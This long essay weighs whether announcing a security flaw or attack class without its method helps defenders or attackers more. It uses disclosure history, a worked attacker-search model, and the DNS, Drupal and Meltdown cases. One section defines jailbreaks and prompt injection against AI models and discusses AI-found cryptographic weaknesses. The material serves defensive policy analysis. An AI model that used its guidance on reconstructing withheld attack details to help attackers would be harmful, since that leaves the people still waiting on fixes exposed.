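# Partial disclosure of AI attack classes: whether it helps defenders or attackers more

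## What does partial disclosure reveal, and what does it hold back?

Partial disclosure means telling the public that a security flaw or a kind of attack exists without revealing how it works. For example, on December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish their methods.

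People in computer security have argued for decades about whether such warnings do more to help attackers or the people they target, and they use some specific terms in this debate. A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that someone can abuse, for instance to break in. An exploit is a tool for abusing a vulnerability, and a patch is the developer's change that removes the mistake. An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same underlying weakness, perhaps in hundreds of products.

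The exposure window runs from the discovery of a flaw until its potential victims have protection. In his *Crypto-Gram Newsletter*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) graphed the danger over a similar window. Danger rises when someone finds the flaw, rises further as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes an exploit. It falls after a patch comes out, but never to zero, because many people do not install it. Everyone in the dispute wants the area under that curve to be small, but they disagree about whether publishing details shrinks it.

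### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of networked computing, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and waited. CERT, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports founded in 1988, checked the reports, alerted vendors and published details only once a fix existed. By Schneier's account, this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Some threatened the researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years. *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman's short history of the hackers who helped create the security industry, describes how vendors in the 1990s dismissed flaws as "theoretical". The hacker group L0pht responded with the tagline "make the theoretical practical", and others posted flaws to mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This practice, called full disclosure, meant publishing everything needed to understand and reproduce a flaw. Its supporters knew that criminals also read the lists,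 but they bet that public pressure would make vendors fix flaws faster than criminals could use them.

That bet looked worse in 2001, after Code Red, Nimda and other worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) had spread through networks around the world. Scott Culp, then manager of Microsoft's security response centre, pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that every one of these worms used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some worms copied the published code down to the file names. This is good evidence that publication contributed. Culp also noted that vendors had issued patches as much as a year in advance, and that few people had installed them. He took this to show that publishing exploits does not spur users to act, but it suggests equally that a plain warning with a fix attached does not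 spur them much either.

Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, which ends with a fix or a deadline. In 2001 CERT gave vendors 45 days and Microsoft proposed 30, though CERT passed the details to paying subscribers immediately. Schneier favoured advance notice but saw problems with creating a special group of insiders. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) puts the common baseline at 90 days. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, follows that rule and allows 30 more days if a patch exists but is not yet widely installed. CERT's coordination centre still starts from 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws, allows 120. Many companies also pay finders directly through bug bounties, which *The regimes of ethical hacking*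 (2025) treats as a third regime after full and coordinated disclosure. Most bounty programmes let the company decide whether the public ever learns of the flaw.

By 2006, partial disclosure had been named "faux disclosure". Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, recommended an essay that used the term for a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference, where two researchers showed a video of themselves taking control of an Apple laptop in under a minute. Schneier objected that only full disclosure forces vendors to fix anything. A reply on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), amended this to say that the *threat* of full disclosure forces them. The amendment explains why coordination with a deadline works at all. It also shows that some partial disclosures are weaker than others, because a finder who promises never to publish the details, instead of setting a date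 for them, gives up that threat and has to hope that fear of the attack itself will move people.

### A scale of detail

Partial disclosures vary widely in how much they reveal. In an invented case, hospitals use a patient-records program, Wardbook, which emails a six-digit code to staff who have forgotten their password. The codes look random, but anyone who knows how the program makes them can predict them. Someone who finds this flaw can choose among six levels of detail when disclosing it.

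| Step | What becomes public | In the Wardbook case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No announcement |
| 1 | Existence | Some widely used hospital software has a serious flaw |
| 2 | What the flaw affects | It is in Wardbook, versions 4 to 6, and lets outsiders take over staff accounts |
| 3 | The general mechanism | Wardbook's password-reset codes are predictable |
| 4 | The method | The codes depend on the server's clock, and here is how to calculate them |
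| 5 | A working tool | A program that takes a username and opens the account |

At step 0 the hospitals don't know about the flaw, so they can do nothing about it, though Wardbook's maker can prepare a patch if the finder has told it privately. Attackers who don't know about the flaw have no reason to pick Wardbook out of thousands of other programs, but any who already know keep using it. Schneier noted that attackers had sometimes known of flaws for months or years before the vendor did. Silence protects people only until rediscovery, when someone else finds the same flaw independently.

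Step 1, the existence notice, has little immediate effect in a hospital. Administrators can test their backups, watch their logs and keep staff free for an urgent patch without knowing which program is at fault. Attackers learn that hospital software contains something worth finding. A notice this vague is also easy to deny. Schneier warned that when a researcher publishes only vague statements, the vendor can claim that the flaw is not real.

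Most practical protection becomes possible at step 2, and Culp would have stopped there. His rule was to wait for the patch, then publish which products have the flaw, what damage it allows and what users can do. He argued that an administrator needs no more, just as nobody has to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. For Wardbook he is right if a patch exists. Without one, the finder can advise hospitals to switch off password resets, but then the steps can't be kept separate, because any attacker can learn from the advice where to look. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes a similar case from December 2026, in which an outside expert inferred the likely target from which algorithms the official guidance flagged.

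Step 3 turns one flaw into an attack class. Makers of other programs can now check whether their own reset codes are predictable, which they would not have thought to do from the name Wardbook alone. Attackers can run the same check on the same programs. To attack Wardbook itself, they still have to work out the withheld details from the published hints, which is called reconstruction. A competent programmer who knows that the codes follow a pattern has a fairly short list of patterns to try.

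At step 4, outside researchers can confirm the flaw and look for gaps in the patch. But Schneier thought that only demonstration code can settle whether a patch works, and vendors had also dismissed written descriptions as theoretical. At this step, anyone who can program can also write an exploit. At step 5, attackers no longer need to know how to program. Schneier estimated that this raises the danger by orders of magnitude, since people who understand nothing about the flaw can run the tool, and copies of it are free. Hospitals can also use the tool to test their own servers, but that benefit is much smaller than the added danger.

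So the steps help different attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it alone. The zone depends on what the publication contains. Ready-made code mainly helps novices, while an insight alone helps experts who had almost discovered it themselves. Withholding steps 4 and 5 therefore stops the many unskilled attackers but does much less to stop the few very good ones.

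### Ideas, data and attention

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. Three of these forms fit the scale and help describe the kind of harm each step risks.

A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and steps 4 and 5 fall into this category. Step 3 is an *idea hazard*, which comes from a general idea without the detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something potent, even when the ideas or data are already "known", and it is the main danger at steps 1 and 2. Attackers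 already knew that hospitals use Wardbook, but the announcement singles it out.

The sorting is slightly imprecise, because Bostrom also counts the mere demonstration that something is possible as valuable information, and discusses it under idea hazards. If most experts had thought an attack impossible, a notice that it exists is more than a pointer, because it removes a doubt that may have kept capable people from trying. A notice of another bug in a records program removes no such doubt, so two announcements at step 1 can reveal very different amounts.

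Step 0 has its own attention hazard, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom remarks that "secrets have a special allure". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes a recent case in which cryptographers who had formed a group to offer measured guidance set off speculation merely by announcing that the group existed and would make a statement. Bostrom says he does not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, so his typology can show how a warning might help an attacker, but not how much.

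### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that AI systems find

Some attacks target AI systems. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. AI systems can also discover attacks, and these can target anything, including the encryption on a bank's website.

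Researchers in both areas have often published freely. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. They contacted the defences' designers before releasing the code for every attack (step 5). In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. The December weaknesses, by contrast, are in cryptography that people rely on now, and the company withheld the method.

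Publishing everything is easiest to defend where a fix is quick. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders because developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. They caution against assuming the same of AI research, but two questions from their framework apply to both kinds of attack, namely whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, but the weakness may be so deep in how such models work that no small change removes it. In cryptography, replacement standards exist, but an enormous number of organisations have to install them. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 for their own systems, after bringing the date forward by years.

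Some flaws have no easy patch, as Shevlane and Dafoe's example of a lock shows. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from any single ordinary key. He wrote that no simple and complete countermeasure existed short of replacing the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Someone who finds a deep flaw in AI models or cryptography is in much the same position, and has to decide how much to disclose even though other people will go without protection for a long time.

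### Time for defenders, or directions for attackers

The case for warning rests on the long delay in replacing vulnerable systems. The weakness exists whether or not anyone mentions it, and the finder is rarely the only one looking. If replacement takes years, the date on which people start matters more than almost anything else, and a bare notice is enough to make them start. They do not need the method, because the remedy is to move to something else. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, where the design of a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Attackers still have to work out the method themselves, and the few who could do so from a hint are the ones most likely to have found the flaw anyway. On this view, a finder who stays silent is putting other people's security at risk without telling them. The joint statement of December 2026 takes the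 same view, saying that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act".

The opposing case is that partial disclosure helps attackers more than defenders. There are countless ways to do harm, and Bostrom describes the adversary's problem as a "vast search task". Attackers who know that a search will succeed, and roughly where to look, can commit money and people to it that would otherwise have been a foolish gamble. Defenders get much less from the same information. They are numerous and slow, they cannot check a claim that comes without evidence, and the record of 2001 suggests that many will do nothing even when a patch is available. Those who do react may react badly. Soghoian fears that panic will drive a rushed migration that takes important systems down. Making the warning more precise does not solve this problem because, as Bostrom observes, the better defenders focus on their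 greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary.

Each side can accept most of the other's facts. They disagree about how much sooner the warning brings protection and how much sooner it brings the attack.

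## How can a warning without a method change the odds?

A simple model puts the two delays, of protection and of attack, on the same scale. It starts with the attackers, for whom looking for a flaw is an investment that may return nothing. Suppose that a month of searching costs them c. If the flaw exists, a month's work has a chance λ (the Greek letter lambda) of finding it, and finding it is worth V. Attackers do not know that the flaw exists, but they believe it with probability p. Searching makes sense for them when the expected return exceeds the cost:

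p × λ × V > c

The model is only an illustration, and all the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a gang is deciding whether to search hospital software for a serious flaw like the one in Wardbook, the imaginary patient-records program. A month's search costs $10,000 and has a 2% chance of finding a flaw if one exists. Finding one would be worth $1 million. If the gang thinks a flaw is 20% likely, the expected return is $4,000, so it doesn't search. Then someone publishes an existence notice, and the gang believes it. Now that the gang is almost certain a flaw exists, the expected return rises to nearly $20,000 and the search is worth the money.

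A bare notice can raise p no higher than 1, which limits its effect. In this example, the notice multiplies the return by five. But attackers who were already 90% sure that some serious flaw remained would gain almost nothing from it, and they are probably at least that sure about most large programs.

Naming the affected product raises λ, which can usually increase much more. If the gang had been dividing its effort among twenty programs, learning that the flaw is in Wardbook raises its monthly chance of finding it from 2% to about 40%. Its expected return rises to $400,000, twenty times what it was when the gang knew only that the flaw was in hospital software. The bare notice had multiplied the return by five.

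A notice also affects when attackers give up. A gang that is 60% sure the flaw exists will start searching without a notice, but each month without a find makes it less confident. After about twenty months its confidence drops below 50%, the expected return no longer covers the cost, and it stops. If the flaw does exist, the gang had only a one-in-three chance of finding it by then. A gang that knows the flaw exists keeps searching, because failing to find it doesn't suggest that there is nothing to find.

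A warning can discourage attackers in one way, by lowering V. If the hospitals respond by switching off the vulnerable feature within six months, a gang with a 2% chance of finding the flaw each month has about one chance in nine of finding it in time, and would then have little time to use it. This may keep attackers from starting, but only if they believe the hospitals will act.

### The missing physics papers

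Silence can also raise p. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. American physicists published nothing in response. According to a passage that JF Ptak Science Books quotes, Igor Golovin, a supporter of the Soviet bomb programme's leader, Igor Kurchatov, later said this silence was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

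Flyorov joined the air force after the German invasion, but he kept arguing for nuclear research. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, he noticed that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

The American physicists had imposed this censorship on themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a Secret*, but they did not hide it well. During the war, TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of publications, and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little open research remained.

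There is only weak evidence that silence gave away the atomic bomb, though the story is sometimes told that way. A spy in London had already confirmed by September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Another review of Holloway's book, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Allied plans, in early 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter. The case shows that a capable outsider can infer a secret from silence, but not that the inference changed what happened.

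The inference was also less certain than it looks in hindsight. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing other war work, and the same could have been true in America. Suppose a physicist initially gave a secret project one chance in ten, and expected papers to disappear nine times in ten if the project existed and three times in ten if it did not. The empty journals would then raise the physicist's estimate to one in four, which is a big change but still far from confirmation.

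Silence is informative only when people expected to hear something. Nobody notices when an unknown researcher doesn't publish a bug. But if a laboratory that regularly publishes its attacks on ciphers suddenly stopped, its silence might raise p nearly as much as a notice would.

### From searching to months of danger

Comparing a warning with silence requires two more quantities. The first, h, is the chance in any month that some attacker finds the flaw. A warning can raise h by attracting more searchers and by raising each searcher's λ. The second, W, is the length of the exposure window in months. If attackers find the flaw in month 10 of a 24-month window, their advantage is the remaining 14 months, during which they can use the flaw and the victims have no protection.

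If h stays constant, the chance that attackers have found the flaw by month t is 1 − e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up this chance over the whole window gives the average advantage:

expected months of advantage = W − (1 − e^(−hW)) / h

When hW is small, the chance that attackers have the flaw rises in nearly a straight line, from zero at the start to hW at the end. The expected advantage is the area under that line, a triangle with base W and height hW, so it simplifies to about hW²/2.

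The danger grows roughly with the square of the window, W, because a longer window gives attackers more time to find the flaw and more time to use it. Halving W therefore cuts the danger to about a quarter, while halving h, the rate at which attackers find the flaw, only cuts it in half. A warning reduces the danger when it multiplies h by less than about (old W / new W)².

In the example below, attackers have a 1% monthly chance of finding the flaw if nobody says anything, and defenders take two years to replace the vulnerable system. A warning makes attackers five times as likely to find it each month.

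| Choice | h | W | Expected months of attacker advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.01 | 24 | 2.7 |
| Warning, window halved | 0.05 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Warning, window cut to a quarter | 0.05 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Warning, defenders can do nothing | 0.05 | 24 | 10.0 |

Halving the window justifies only about a fourfold increase in h, so a fivefold increase makes the warning slightly worse than silence. Cutting the window to six months would justify a sixteenfold increase, so the warning is clearly worth giving. With the exact formula, the warning breaks even if defenders finish in a little over 11 months. If they have no remedy, it almost quadruples the danger. Attackers learn the same thing from all three warnings, so the results differ only because of what defenders do with them.

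### What attackers already know

The worked example assumes that no attacker knows about the flaw at the start. If one does, they have the full 24 months to use it under silence, but only 12 if a warning halves the window. The warning in the second row is therefore better than silence once the chance of prior discovery exceeds about 3%. Finders can rarely rule out a 3% chance, which is a strong argument for giving a warning whenever defenders can act on it.

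The result is similar if attackers don't yet know about the flaw but are likely to find it soon. With a monthly chance of 20%, silence gives them about 19 months of advantage out of 24. A warning that helps them find the flaw five times as fast but halves the window gives them 11. The approximate rule would have rejected this warning, because it is unreliable when hW is large. When attackers are nearly certain to find the flaw early, helping them find it adds little to their advantage, which depends almost entirely on the length of the window. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion from a game between software vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also discloses the flaw. In this game, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search at low cost for flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed.

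In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) had already sorted disclosures by the same two effects, how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. He began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "no security through obscurity", from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from soldiers. Disclosure mainly helps defenders in the open-source case and attackers in the military case. If it helps neither side much, the information is effectively in the public domain already. If it helps both a lot, Swire calls it information sharing.

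Most of the difficult partial disclosures belong to information sharing, where "high" and "low" are too imprecise to give an answer. One way to be more precise is to compare the increase in h with the square of the reduction in W. David Byrden (2004), an early reader, rightly objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that it is an oversimplification to assume disclosure covers every detail. Two announcements of the same flaw can fall into different boxes, depending on how much each reveals.

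Swire explains the two slogans by arguing that secrecy works best against a first attack. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), compares it to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next ones have heard about the pit and walk around it. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms again and again with little effort or risk, and they can tell each other what they learn. For the same reason, a withheld method is hard to keep secret. A programmer who has heard that Wardbook's codes are predictable can install a copy at home and test one guess after another, and no hospital will notice. If the only copy ran on the maker's own servers, each wrong guess would risk detection, and λ would be lower.

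*Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that some secrets are better than others. Cryptographers try to rely only on secret keys, because they can use different keys in different places and calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A secret algorithm has neither advantage. The same is true of a withheld attack method. If it leaks, the finder cannot replace it with a new one, and nobody can calculate in advance how long a skilled outsider will need to reconstruct it.

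So h is mostly a guess, and probably too low. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, makes this criticism of Swire's variable for how much attackers learn from each attack, which he thinks is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. Defenders who set it too low assume attackers will need weeks, and then make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate. Shostack also pointed out that attackers need only enough information, not all of it. Swire saw that this helps the case for disclosure, because attackers who can manage with incomplete information are more likely to have what they need already.

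A large reduction in the window leaves room for such mistakes. If the warning cuts W from 24 months to 6, it would still be slightly better than silence even if the new h were 0.20 instead of the 0.05 the finder estimated. If W falls only to 12 months, there is no room for error.

### What makes defenders move

The table treats W as given, but people choose how quickly to act. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model this choice in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A social planner, representing a body such as CERT, decides how long to keep a flaw secret after telling the vendor, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society. The planner therefore shortens the protected period, because the approaching disclosure pushes the vendor to release the patch sooner, sometimes exactly at the deadline. A longer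 period does not always produce a better patch.

Their result supports deadlines more than it supports warnings. The vendor in the model hurries because of what will become public at the end of the period. A notice without a deadline can still shorten W by causing customers to complain, but that is probably less reliable. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), which used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus, provides some evidence suggesting that disclosure itself speeds up patches in practice.

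A patch also protects only those who install it. The simple model assumes that everyone is protected on the same day, and dropping that assumption changes the result a lot. Suppose that some organisations act on the warning and finish within 6 months, while the others ignore it and still take 24. Attackers then have an advantage of 0.8 months over those who act and 10.0 months over those who don't, compared with 2.7 months over everyone if no warning had been given. On average, the warning is better than silence only if at least about 80% of organisations act on it. Even then, the rest are much worse off than if nobody had said anything.

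This is uncomfortable because there is no reason to think the slow organisations are less important. A small hospital may ignore a warning because it has one overworked administrator. Arora, Telang and Xu find a similar conflict with workarounds, which are steps users can take before a patch exists. Workarounds give the planner more leverage and a reason to disclose earlier, but they can increase the total cost to society because users who can apply them leave those who cannot worse off.

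Private warnings, where possible, avoid part of this problem. Swire concludes that secrecy suits a military setting because commanders can verify who their own people are and order them to improve their defences. Disclosure helps defenders more when there are many users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. Hospitals running Wardbook are much closer to this second case. The maker can prepare the patch in secret, but thousands of strangers eventually have to hear about it, and some attackers will too.

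### When the months are not alike

A constant h is not very realistic. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a model of patch timing that drops this assumption, because people find flaws in clusters, especially soon after a program comes out. Attackers probably also search hardest in the first weeks after a warning. In the worst case, every discovery that would have happened during the window happens on the first day. This roughly doubles the expected advantage. It rises from 0.8 to 1.6 months for the six-month warning, which is still better than silence, but from 3.0 to 5.4 months for the twelve-month warning.

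Better search tools have the opposite effect. If attackers' chances rise steadily as their tools improve, the last months of a long window are the most dangerous, and a shorter window avoids them. If h starts near zero and grows in proportion to time, the expected advantage grows with the cube of W, so halving the window would justify up to an eightfold increase in the attackers' chances instead of a fourfold one. Someone who expects AI to make flaws much easier to find next year should therefore be more willing to give a warning now, if the warning does shorten the window.

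Early months of exposure may also matter more than later ones because some damage is permanent, as when an eavesdropper has already copied private messages. An attack that everyone notices also serves as a warning. If defenders received no early warning but discovered the first attack immediately and could protect themselves six months later, the attackers' expected advantage under silence would fall from 2.7 months to 1.1, not much worse than the 0.8 months with an early warning. Early warnings are therefore worth much more against quiet attacks, such as espionage, than against noticeable attacks that defenders can respond to quickly.

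None of this includes the harm a warning itself can cause, such as rushed changes that break working systems. A finder could add that to the warning's total as extra months of harm. If it came to two months, it would cancel the advantage of even the warning that cut the window to six months.

### Does the same reasoning apply to AI?

Most of these arguments come from ordinary software, where attackers often find flaws independently and patches are quick. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their framework partly to see how well the arguments hold when those conditions change. They begin with "counterfactual possession," which is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. In the model, this determines the starting value of h and the chance that some attacker already knows about the flaw.

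How much a warning increases h also depends on whether attackers can absorb and apply what they read. A warning without a method leaves attackers to do most of the work themselves, though defensive advice can also help them, because a description of how to detect an attack may suggest how to avoid detection. On the defenders' side, the length of the window depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe also say that merely sounding the alarm is useful if there are many hidden weaknesses and defenders do not know which one to worry about, but redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. However, a long list of possible weaknesses also makes the attackers' search hard, so a pointer helps them under the same conditions.

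Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out of their calculation researchers' common excuse that publishing does little harm because another group would soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, two laboratories could each reveal a target because each correctly expects the other to do so.

Their main example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news and fake reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, criticised OpenAI for waiting several months, when software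 vulnerabilities are often disclosed after about one. A month is reasonable for software because the vendor can use it to write a patch, but no patch can stop people from believing a fake news article.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the norms of software security transfer poorly to AI, because attacks that use AI often exploit people's habits instead of code. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. A warning alone burdens people and may also make them distrust true information. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

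The paper's conclusion is tentative because it rests on a framework and a few examples rather than a count of cases. The paper also deals mainly with AI as a tool for deceiving people. If an AI system finds a flaw in a cipher, the ordinary questions about disclosing software flaws apply.

A company can quickly fix a jailbreak centrally when the model runs only on its own servers, but not once people can download the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that a developer cannot make anyone install an improved version, and that people who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep the old one. The attacker is then also the user, so the window never closes. A warning leaves W unchanged, and by the break-even rule any warning that raises h does harm on balance. It can still help potential victims, but their protection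 has to come from outside the model, such as from a better spam filter or a bank that calls back before it transfers money.

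## What happened when software and chip flaws were announced before their details?

Several announcements since 2008 show how quickly attackers and defenders moved after a partial disclosure. These cases are not a representative sample, because people remember the dramatic ones and unnoticed attacks leave no record.

### Thirteen days of secrecy about DNS

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most computers send their DNS requests to a shared server, which looks up the address and stores it for later requests. In an attack called cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false address into that store and can then send the server's users to a fake copy of their bank's website.

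Cache poisoning was already well known. A server accepts an answer only if its identification number matches the question's, so a forger has to guess among 65,536 possible numbers. After a failed attempt, the forger used to face a long wait, because the server had stored the real answer and would not ask again until it expired. Kaminsky found that a forger could avoid the wait by asking about one made-up name after another and putting the false address in the additional information sent with the forged reply. The patch made servers vary a second number, the port, which a reply also has to match, and this raised the number of combinations to about a billion.

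Kaminsky explained the DNS flaw privately to vendors at a meeting in March, and they released their patches together on July 8. The public learned what the flaw affected and how serious it was. Kaminsky withheld the method, which he planned to present at the Black Hat conference on August 6, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public. Edge (2008) reported in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that they largely ignored the request.

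The secret lasted 13 of the planned 30 days, by CircleID's count. On July 21 Halvar Flake, an expert in taking software apart to see how it works, posted a guess about the flaw on a blog. A few hours later the security company Matasano, which knew the real details, confirmed it. *Researcher Spills Beans on DNS Flaw Specs*, published by TechNewsWorld, describes how the company removed its post and apologised for having "dropped the ball". By then people who followed the blog through feed readers had copies, and one of them reposted the explanation to a mailing list that evening under the title *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008). Natron judged that Flake's guess was close but incomplete and that Matasano had supplied the missing part. So an outsider worked out most of the flaw in 13 days, and it is unclear how much longer the rest would have taken without an insider's help.

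Attackers then moved fast. According to CircleID's timeline (2008), attack code was public by July 23, and possible first attacks were reported on July 28. Vamosi (2008) reported in *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details* that Kaminsky declined to discuss who had said what and told people to patch immediately. Anyone who installed the patch within two weeks of the announcement was ahead of the first public exploit. eWeek's *DNS Flaw Underscores Danger of Taking Web Security for Granted* concluded from Kaminsky's figures in August that a significant number of companies had done so.

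Withholding the details therefore gave defenders about two weeks, which were useful because the patch already existed. But the patch made forgery much harder, not impossible, and by August Kaminsky and others knew of 15 ways to run the attack.

### Why a patch is also a hint

Anyone who compared the old and new versions of the DNS software could see that the patch made servers vary their ports, which suggested that the flaw was related to forged replies.

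In its disclosure FAQ, Google Project Zero (2019) says that a public source code change that fixes a flaw usually amounts to disclosing it, even if the change isn't labelled as a security fix. Attackers study patches and quickly work out the details. Most defenders lack the resources to do the same analysis, so keeping the details secret after a patch comes out can leave them knowing less than attackers do. This is one reason the team publishes its technical reports 30 days after a fix.

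On March 21, 2018, the security team of Drupal, free software for running websites, announced that it would release a patch for a highly critical flaw during a ninety-minute window on March 28. It advised site owners to keep that time free because attackers might develop exploits within hours or days. The team withheld all other details of the flaw, including its type, but could keep them secret for only a week, because anyone would be able to read the patch once it was released.

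Attackers took longer than the team had feared. On April 12, fifteen days after the patch, researchers at the company Check Point publicly explained the flaw, and someone else soon posted a working exploit. Automated attacks on unpatched sites followed within hours. The advance notice probably helped attackers very little, because they had seven days to search a large program without knowing what to look for, and after that the patch revealed the flaw. Site owners who read the notice knew when to expect the patch, but the notice did not help those who still had not installed it two weeks later, and theirs were the sites attackers hit.

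### The patches that gave away Meltdown

A flaw is harder to keep secret when many companies have to work on the fix. In 2017, an unusually large number of companies tried to keep a processor design flaw secret while they worked on one.

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but small traces remain, for instance in how long it later takes to fetch a piece of data. A malicious program can measure these delays and infer information it should not be able to read, such as passwords or encryption keys. Meltdown uses this technique to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Spectre causes another program to leak its own data through speculative operations.

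Jann Horn, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, reported Meltdown and Spectre to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017. Project Zero extended its usual 90-day disclosure deadline to January 9, 2018 after consulting the companies developing the fixes. By July 2025, it had extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws.

The fix for Meltdown had to go into Linux, whose developers discuss and publish their changes openly. The fix built on KAISER, a patch that researchers at Graz University of Technology had written against a much weaker attack. In the autumn the Graz team noticed that engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were working hard on KAISER without always explaining why. According to Taipei Times (2018), which reprinted interviews with several of the discoverers, Amazon found that one patch made some operations take about 400% longer, and still wanted every Linux user to have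 it. Accepting that slowdown made no sense if the patch only stopped the weaker attack, so the Graz researchers concluded that the companies were secretly fixing something much worse. On December 3 they proved that Meltdown worked.

The Graz team had an advantage over most outsiders. Anders Fogh, a malware researcher, had suggested the idea to them more than a year earlier, but they had thought it too big a mistake for Intel to have made. In July 2017 Fogh also published an account of a failed attempt at the attack. A team at the German company Cyberus started from that account and got the attack working in late November. In cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), Fogh attributes such coincidences to researchers reading the same papers and so following the same paths. Even so, the patches gave the Graz team a reason to believe the attack was possible, which they had lacked.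 In the model's terms, the patches raised p for people who already had a high λ.

A more specific clue appeared on December 26, when an AMD engineer, Lendacky (2017), in *x86/cpu, x86/pti*, asked Linux developers to leave the new protection off on AMD processors. Lendacky wrote that those chips do not allow "speculative references" to reach privileged data in the way the protection guards against. This came close to naming the mechanism in public, eight days before anyone officially announced the flaw.

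An outsider with less expertise guessed the wrong mechanism. python sweetness' *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018), a blog post of January 1, drew on evidence collected in a few hours over the holiday. Someone had removed comments from the code, and the main documentation was missing. Developers had accepted a major change to memory management in under three months, and the code switched itself on only when it detected an affected processor. The blogger correctly inferred an embargoed hardware flaw that threatened the large cloud companies, but the post's best guess at the mechanism was a new form of Rowhammer, an unrelated attack that corrupts memory chips.

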